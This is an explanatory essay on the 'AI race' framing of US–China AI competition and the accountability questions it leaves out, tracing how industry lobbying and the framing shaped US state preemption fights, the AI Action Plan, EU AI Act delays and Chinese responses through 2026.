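# The AI race framing and the question of accountability: who leads, and who answers for the results

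## What is the AI race framing, and what does it leave out?

The AI race framing describes AI development as a contest that one company or country will win. People who argue this way judge a policy by its effect on who leads. To them, a safety rule that slows American companies looks bad because it helps China. Export controls, which bar or limit the sale of goods such as advanced AI chips to named countries, look good if they slow China down. Most of the argument concerns the United States and China, where most frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) are based.

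A different approach starts from accountability, a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Its advocates ask who answers for what AI systems do, to whom, and whether the companies and governments involved deserve trust.

The race framing is common in Washington. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and called on the country to "outrace [China] in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this statement as an example of how the framing is used to argue against rules. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* notes that the White House used the same phrase in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025.

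### Companies and states

"The AI race" refers to two contests. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, investment and researchers, while states compete for economic and military power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the two separately, as a corporate AI race and a military AI arms race, and traces both to the fear that whoever does not build and deploy quickly will not survive.

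Company and state races can also merge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on simulation games about AI development, distinguishes races between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Company races emerged especially when governments gave developers broad freedom and ignored the risks. Direct races between states occurred in a large minority of games and often required nationalisation, because companies held the research advantage. Games are weak evidence of what real governments will do, but they suggest that the form of the race depends partly on governments' choices.

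The distinction matters for policy because a company can lose the race against other companies while its country wins the race against other countries. If one American developer overtakes another, America's position barely changes. A rule that drives some customers away from one developer is therefore not necessarily a national loss, although companies have a reason to present it as one. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

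### Race, arms race and competition

Writers on AI often use "race", "arms race" and "competition" interchangeably. The words describe different situations.

| | Race | Arms race | Economic competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it ends | One party reaches the goal first | No fixed end: each side builds because the other does | No end: products and firms come and go |
| Who takes part | Companies or states | States | Companies in many markets, under rules that states set |
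| What one side's gain means for the other | A loss | Often a loss for both, who spend more and end up less secure | Sometimes a gain, through trade and shared knowledge |
| What AI is | The prize, or the way to it | A weapon | A technology with many uses |

A race in the strict sense needs a finish line, and some people think AI has one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". It relies on the ideas of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. (Since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) According to the doctrine, AI systems will eventually do most of the work of AI research, so progress will no longer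 depend on human experts. The leader's systems would then improve faster than anyone else's, widening its lead. The leader would use them for weapons, cyberattack and industrial production, and gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that its holder could establish lasting dominance over all rivals.

If any step fails, the outcome changes. Amadori and colleagues compare the doctrine with two others. In one, people lose control of superintelligence, so the race ends without a human winner. In the other, AI takes over much of the work people do but doesn't give any country mastery over the rest, so "winning" means something closer to a large market share.

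Even on the dominance view, reaching superintelligence first would not by itself stop a rival from reaching it second. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that lasting dominance might require either widespread destruction followed by continual monitoring, or a threat of annihilation credible enough to force permanent submission. Few people take "winning the race" to mean this, and the essay calls on politicians who do mean it to say so in public.

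An arms race requires a security dilemma but no finish line. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less secure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the mere possibility of superintelligence arriving suddenly could set off an arms race. It adds that at most one party could win such a race, and that nothing guarantees the winner would be the United States. The military competition may be more accurately described as several races than as one. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) describes overlapping competitions in fields such as nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare, each aided by AI.

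Economists tend to emphasize adoption, the use of AI across an economy. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, compares AI to electricity and telecommunications, technologies whose benefits came from broad use. On this view, adoption can matter more than building the most capable models. In TIME's *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China* (2026), Jared Cohen, an executive at the bank Goldman Sachs, describes several contests, over open and closed models, AGI and everyday use, and expects leadership to be "partial and temporary". He still wants democracies to compete in all of them, so doubting that there is a single race doesn't require giving up on competition.

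What do governments themselves think they are doing? Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter took up the question in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), which analyses 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German summary of the work, compare the papers with the arms race model on four points:

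- The pay-offs are uncertain. The papers treat talent and patents as national assets in a contest, yet they also praise common standards, from which everyone can gain. The EU leans towards cooperation and the United States towards leadership.
- In an arms race each state acts as a single unit. In these papers, governments steer networks of companies, universities and ministries.
- Security is one motive among several, alongside wealth and status.
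- AI sometimes appears as a weapon (one Chinese document mentions "killer bees"), but far more often as a key technology for growth or social change.

Schmid and colleagues call this mixture a "geopolitical innovation race", in which parties compete for technological supremacy while continuing to cooperate. They find "innovation race" alone too narrowly economic, and they want governments to drop "arms race" because it oversimplifies and risks escalation. Their evidence includes strategy papers, which show how governments imagine the contest but may not reflect how they behave. They report that all three powers presented AI as an instrument of national interest more than as a "superintelligence". That finding may be out of date, since the official papers that the summary cites are from 2017 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Their preferred term also keeps the word "race", so it retains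 some of the metaphor's influence.

### Who answers, and to whom

These models mostly leave out what happens inside the winning country. Amadori and colleagues address this briefly when they doubt that a state that "wins" could stay stable internally. A national lead does not determine who controls the leading systems, who bears the harm when they fail, or who can object.

This missing part is usually called accountability, a word people use loosely. It grew out of bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, whereas citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. The most useful definition here comes from Mark Bovens's study of European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify its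 conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, from a fine to public disgrace.

A developer that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but if no particular body can question the report, Bovens would not call that accountability. Consultation doesn't qualify either, because it gathers views beforehand and doesn't judge conduct. Consequences must be possible, since otherwise the developer is only volunteering information, but they need not follow every time, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave the punishment to parliament.

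Bovens then sorts cases with four questions: to whom the actor owes an account, who the actor is, what the account is about, and why the actor feels obliged to give it. The second question is hard to answer because so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it, which Bovens calls "the problem of many hands". AI products raise the same problem, since one company may train a model, another may build a product on it and a third may use that product to screen job applicants. The fourth question is also difficult for companies. A minister answers to parliament because voters delegated power through parliament to the minister. Nobody delegated power to a frontier developer in that way, so the obligation has to come from law, contracts or the company's own promises.

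Institutional trust is people's willingness to rely on a company, regulator or government, while trustworthiness is whether that body deserves it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, complains that public debate dwells on trust and neglects trustworthiness. A 2007 British poll found that 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. The poll measured attitudes, which can differ from what the evidence supports. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents mistrusted a vaccine that was safer than the disease. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing with the banker James Bardrick, O'Neill names honesty, competence and reliability as the standards for judging who deserves trust. The sensible aim is well-placed trust and mistrust, because simply increasing trust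 would also help fraudsters like Madoff.

Most people cannot inspect an AI model, just as they cannot inspect a bank's books, so they need indirect evidence. A third-party audit, in which an independent body examines a developer's models or safety practices, can provide some. O'Neill criticizes some schemes of this kind for creating perverse incentives, such as when staff focus on filling in forms instead of on the patient, and others for producing reports that outsiders cannot use. O'Neill also points out that polls in Britain generally showed declining trust during decades of heavier accountability.

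### One bill, judged in two ways

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require frontier developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities, send the results to a regulator and wait thirty days before releasing it.

A legislator who thinks in terms of the race will first ask how long the bill would delay developers in practice and whether Chinese developers face a delay too. The legislator will also ask whether a month's lead is worth much, given knowledge spillover, the spread of technical advances from the leader to rivals by publication, copying, hiring or theft. If the bill is before an American state, the same legislator may prefer pre-emption, a national law or order that overrides state laws on the subject, so that developers do not face fifty sets of tests. The relevant evidence is the performance gap between American and Chinese models, the cost of compliance,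 and the movement of investment and talent. In this framing, the nation is the interested party and the developer is seen as its champion. The developer is also the main source of figures on what the bill would cost.

A legislator concerned with accountability will check the same bill for the parts of accountability that Bovens identifies. Under Bovens's definitions, an order to run tests would by itself be a form of control. It becomes accountability once the developer has to defend its decision to a body that can judge it. So this legislator will ask whether the regulator has staff who can understand the results, whether it can refuse a release, and what happens to a company that hides a failed test. The relevant evidence is the record of past incidents, whether earlier tests predicted how models behaved after release, and whether anyone has ever been penalised. The interested parties are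 the people a bad release could hurt, some of whom live abroad and have no vote. The developer has a different interest. It profits from a favourable verdict, so someone else should check its claims about safety and cost.

This change in the developer's role is probably the biggest difference between the two readings. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the story of a US–China arms race protects companies by making calls for accountability look harmful to the national interest. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, makes the milder point that national security hawks and large technology firms often want the same light rules, which can shape policy without any conspiracy. Sharing an interest with these firms does not make the hawks wrong. Thirty days could matter, and a regulator can be slow or protective of its own powers.

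A country can want both a lead in AI and developers who answer for what they release. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) combines these goals by treating public trust and safety as the way to win, since AI brings power only when people use it widely. That makes the case for safety rules depend on their usefulness in the race. If people adopted AI whether or not they trusted it, this argument for the rules would fail, but the argument from accountability would still hold.

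A reason for wanting to win the AI race can also be a reason to care about accountability. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a frontier developer's case for keeping the United States and its allies ahead, gives as one reason that authoritarian governments could use AI to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale. Anyone who worries about such unaccountable power has some reason to ask whether governments and companies at home are accountable too.

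Legislators can do much to combine competitiveness with accountability when they draft a law. They could let a release go ahead if the regulator misses its deadline, or apply the same tests to foreign models sold in the country as to domestic ones. They could also make the strictest requirements conditional on a rival country adopting similar ones. That condition would need verification, a way to check that the rival is keeping the agreement without taking its word for it.

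## Where did the race story come from, and who has spread it?

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017. That July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. According to Transformer's history of the race rhetoric, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS put their names to a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

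### From Beijing's plan to DeepSeek

Technology companies soon used the story to argue against regulation and breakups at home. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind. The AI Now Institute reports that his notes, which a photographer captured, included an answer to any proposal to split up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Two years earlier Zuckerberg had been courting the Chinese government, and had gone for a publicised jog around Tiananmen Square.

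Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said in 2019 that China was not going to break up its large companies. China then toughened its antitrust enforcement against two of them, Alibaba and Tencent, and adopted new data protection rules, which weakened the claim that only American firms faced regulation.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, gave the story official standing. Its final report in 2021 said that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission closed that October, and in the same month Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led it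 together, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded body with the same stated goals. The AI Now Institute says this is how an occasional talking point became an institution. The new project modelled itself on a 1956 Cold War study programme and described technology platforms as "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore".

Up to this point, the story was mostly about economic and military strength. It gained an end point, AGI, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Senior members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI, and some came to think that it might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had examined that possibility in *Superintelligence* in 2014, but it was new as a premise for policy towards China.

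Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this version its best-known statement in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy capacity. He also presented racing as a route to safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts his argument that a comfortable American lead would leave time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a related strategy that October, in which a group of democracies would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share in the economic benefits by becoming liberal democracies, or face a militarily superior alliance.

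In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) judged that such ideas were gaining influence but had not yet done much to shape military or industrial policy, because most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead. Transformer puts AGI nearer the centre of the Biden administration's thinking. The dates support the paper's more cautious view, at least for the early measures. The administration imposed its first sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the alarm that followed ChatGPT cannot explain them, although some of the people behind the controls had worried about advanced AI for years.

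On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones on reasoning tasks. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to drop an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". But because Trump revoked the order on the day R1 appeared, the model seems to have been a justification found afterwards rather than a cause.

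### What companies asked for

The most detailed attempt to trace who spread the story is *When the chips are down* (April 2026), a study of the technology industry's role by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu's companion article in Transformer sets out much of the evidence, which comes from congressional testimony, policy submissions, essays, advertisements, government contracts and political donations. Liu also interviews specialists on Chinese technology policy and matches what companies said about China with what they wanted from the American government.

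| Who | The argument about China | The request |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Meta) | Rules and break-ups would help Chinese competitors | Lighter privacy and antitrust rules |
| Palantir and Scale AI | America must not fall behind in military AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter export controls on chips |
| Nvidia | America wins when the world uses its technology | Looser export controls on chips |
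| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A Californian safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over that of the Chinese Communist Party | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

Anthropic and Nvidia used the same rivalry to ask for opposite policies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to allow sales of the company's H20 chips to China. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American designs. So the race story alone doesn't determine policy. Each speaker first has to define winning, and several defined it in a way that suited their business.

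Military suppliers did well in these years. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. It is harder to say whether the warnings about China caused any particular award, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

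OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan is the most concentrated example. It named China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI treated the freedom to train models on copyrighted work as a matter of national security. Still, some of the industry's requests that year would have helped the government learn more about what companies were building. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed that federal agencies develop "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system", but it also describes the industry as offering voluntary cooperation in return for relief from rules.

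Companies also paid other people to spread the message. In 2021 an industry lobby group argued in a paper that several antitrust bills would endanger national security, and twelve former senior defence officials followed with a similarly worded letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Meta also launched two super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a third, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

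Lawmakers took up the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, reports that industry witnesses linked American values to the free development of AI and that a number of senators then adopted the link. Senators had other sources for the idea, including the 2021 commission, so the hearings don't prove they learned it from companies. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, gave Liu a simpler explanation of the idea's appeal in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

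### Interest and sincerity

Evidence like Liu's can establish who made the argument, when, and what they stood to gain. It does not establish their motives, because a company can profit from a claim and also believe it. A collection of statements about China also cannot show how often the same companies asked for the same things without mentioning China.

The article's most direct evidence of motive comes from reporting by The New Yorker. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is only one official's judgement, but the official had reason to look into the claim. Aschenbrenner's motive is less clear. Shortly after publishing the essay, he founded a hedge fund that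 invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Either a cynic or someone who believed the whole essay might have founded such a fund.

Liu accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly says that some advocates probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat. It compares the technology industry with interest groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged access to information and exaggerated foreign dangers. The comparison is useful even if no one is lying, because officials who cannot easily judge AI for themselves rely on companies for information, and the companies have little reason to volunteer facts that make China look less threatening.

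Export controls complicate the claim that the race story serves industry. They closed a large market to American chip firms, which left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed stronger controls. Defenders of the race framing can therefore point out that some of its advocates argued against American companies' sales, though they rarely argued against their own. Anthropic buys chips and does not depend on selling them, and the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei's call in September 2026 for AI development to slow down is better evidence of sincerity, because a slowdown would delay Anthropic's products too. But the slowdown was to stop short of costing American firms their lead over China, as Chen (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

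Some of the people who spread the story had no product to sell. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded two influential research organisations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. WIRED traced the key work on the 2022 export controls to several people with links to the Center and to the White House's science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. For people who feared what AGI could do, the possibility that an authoritarian government would build it first was a reason to want America ahead, regardless of profit.

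Liu's article discloses that one foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the centre where Liu works. The study and the article that publicises it are therefore not independent of each other, though the funding does not seem to have softened the account, which names the foundation among those who shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

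Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, makes a stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he argues that the story of a race with China for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says the actual AGI race is mainly between American companies. He considers it dangerous to pretend otherwise because China might respond by starting to race. He also worries that leaders who disagree about whether superintelligence is plausible will misread each other, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do.

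"Fiction" fairly describes only this strong version. China does compete with the United States in AI, and the leaders of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have talked about building AGI. Whether their government is trying to get there first depends on China's plans and spending, and we can't determine that from the rhetoric of American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2026 study and one of the earliest warnings about race talk, and later critics cite this work heavily, so the criticism has fewer independent sources than the number of publications suggests. However, the AI Now Institute used its own evidence to reach similar conclusions about the industry's lobbying in 2023.

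### Early warnings

The first of those warnings came within a year of China's plan, in Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, and argued that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They saw some basis for the talk, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, repeated the warning and added that people who divide the world into an in-group and an out-group tend to devalue the outsiders and stop seeing them as individuals.

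The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He still thought that believing in an arms race was dangerous, because armed forces that feared falling behind might deploy systems before testing them properly.

These critics mostly worried about war and accidents. Kerry McInerney (2024) argued that the story of an AI arms race also draws on anti-Chinese racial rhetoric, with roots in older Western fears of a "yellow peril". In debates about privacy, this rhetoric can be hard to separate from fair criticism. The Chinese government's surveillance of its citizens is well documented, and criticizing it is not prejudice. But the AI Now Institute also found people in policy circles claiming, on loose evidence, that Chinese society cares less about privacy, which is a generalization about a people rather than a criticism of their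 government.

Suspicion can then extend to anyone who works with Chinese colleagues. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", and the head of the American Edge Project said lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

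### How China describes the contest

Chinese officials speak of AI as a technology for everyone's development and blame the United States for turning it into a contest. After Amodei's proposal in September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, Chen reported in the state-run Global Times. In July, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Chinese ambassador Jia Guide had described China as a pioneer in helping other countries share the benefits of AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all technologies that many countries could use at once.

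Chinese scholars develop the argument further. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University, argues that it is misleading to picture the two countries as separate runners because supply chains, researchers and open-source software still connect them. Xiao adds that race talk rewards speed over safety and makes precautions look like hostile moves. Xiao is particularly concerned that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and that two governments that distrust each other would have very little time to find out which it was. Without asking either country to stop competing, Xiao proposes that they manage shared risks separately from that competition, beginning with exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear.

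Scholars in China have limited freedom to contradict their government in public, so their agreement with the Foreign Ministry counts for less than it might elsewhere. But Xiao's arguments are close to those of Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who were under no such pressure.

China also has something to gain from rejecting the word "race". In Chen's article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University objects to using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages". Export controls are an ordinary move for the country leading a race, but they look like an attempt to hold other countries down if AI is a shared project for human development. Describing AI as a shared project suits a country with fewer advanced chips, and it probably appeals to the developing countries whose support China seeks at the United Nations. It also draws attention away from China's own ambition, in the 2017 plan, to lead the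 world by 2030. Both attitudes appear in Chen's article, where an industry analyst praises international cooperation and, in the same interview, declares that the United States will not constrain China's progress.

American rhetoric still affects arguments inside China. Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. At one of the meetings, a Chinese participant said this sentence made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

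## How has the race framing changed law and policy?

The race argument had its first big legislative test in California, a year before the AI Action Plan. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

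Andreessen Horowitz's warning about China was one of several arguments against the bill. OpenAI wrote that the federal government should handle AI because of its importance for national security and competitiveness. Some academics and start-ups feared the bill would hurt open models, because their developers cannot control what other people do with them. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Newsom objected that it sorted models by cost and size, so it would miss smaller models used in dangerous settings. He had also spoken of a chilling effect on AI companies, many of which are based in California, a concern any governor might have about a local industry.

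A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In the meantime, DeepSeek had made Chinese competition look much closer. If fear of China had decided the veto, it should have weighed even more against SB 53.

### Trump's first orders

Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on taking office and three days later signed a replacement directing officials to find and change policies that might hold back American AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes the idea of a race with China as central to this turn against regulation.

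The evidence that the race framing led to the revocation of Biden's order is mixed. The Republican platform promised the revocation in July 2024, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The replacement order likewise called for systems free of ideological bias. Republicans wanted to drop Biden's order for partisan reasons and because they generally disliked regulation, so they would probably have done so even without a Chinese competitor.

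### Paris and Brussels

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told leaders at an international AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the speech as an example of the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that the national security benefits of extra speed always outweigh any risk that oversight could reduce. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed. The declaration was not binding, so the refusals had little legal effect, but they signaled to other governments that they should not expect American support for common rules.

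The European Union already had such rules. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that supply or use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. Two months after the Paris summit, the European Commission published an action plan that committed the EU to becoming "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". That July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began in August as planned. In November, however, it proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

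The Commission had enough reasons of its own for the delay, though American pressure, including Vance's speech, may have helped. Europeans were arguing over digital rules before Trump returned to office, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had described complicated ones as one reason the EU lagged behind the United States and China. The bodies writing the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also running late, so firms would have faced duties without knowing how to meet them. The delay was part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law, which also covered environmental reporting. The Commission's fear of falling behind is a version of the race framing, though one more about growth and investment than military dominance.

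### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to their budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws written specifically to regulate AI, but not general laws that treat AI like any other technology.

Supporters of the ban repeatedly brought up China. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the ban "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". The complaint about differing state rules would make sense even if China had no AI industry, because complying with fifty sets of rules costs money.

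The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by a single vote. The vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the ban, because the bill was more than a thousand pages long and contained most of Trump's tax and spending programme. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI clause and would have opposed the bill because of it.

Senate rules require everything in a budget bill to affect spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it, saying it would leave children and artists unprotected. Her state had recently passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted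 99 to 1 to remove it.

The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, since Cruz also voted for removal once defeat was certain. But supporters of the race argument had a Republican Congress, a sympathetic White House and a well-funded campaign, and they still lost to opponents concerned about children and states' rights.

### The AI Action Plan

Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. Much of the plan follows from that premise. It called for less red tape, faster permits for data centres, and for agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. The funding measure was a weaker form of the policy the Senate had just rejected.

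Other parts of the plan are harder to connect with speed. It proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal government's guidance on AI risk. Companies follow that guidance voluntarily, so deleting the three topics would not let anyone build a model faster. The plan also included safety measures that an administration interested only in deregulation might have left out, such as research into how models work, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. An administration focused on a race can evidently support safety work when it sees the danger as a security threat.

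Military policy followed the framing more closely than civilian policy did. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into various systems and declared that "speed wins". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". Because he named the safety risk and accepted it for the sake of the race, the framing's influence is clearer here than in most of the civilian decisions.

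### From the December order to the next Congress

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to pass pre-emption in Congress, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and presented excessive state regulation as an obstacle to winning it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

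An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Under the US Constitution, normally only a federal statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes, can override one. The administration could still sue states, withhold some money from them and ask Congress to act. In March 2026 it sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal rules would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

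Colorado changed its law before any court had settled the question in its case. The original 2024 act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have made the legislature act sooner, but Colorado might have weakened the law without federal pressure. Polis had openly expressed reservations when he signed the original act and had asked for changes, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

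Congress has meanwhile moved towards a bargain. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, the largest developers would have been audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

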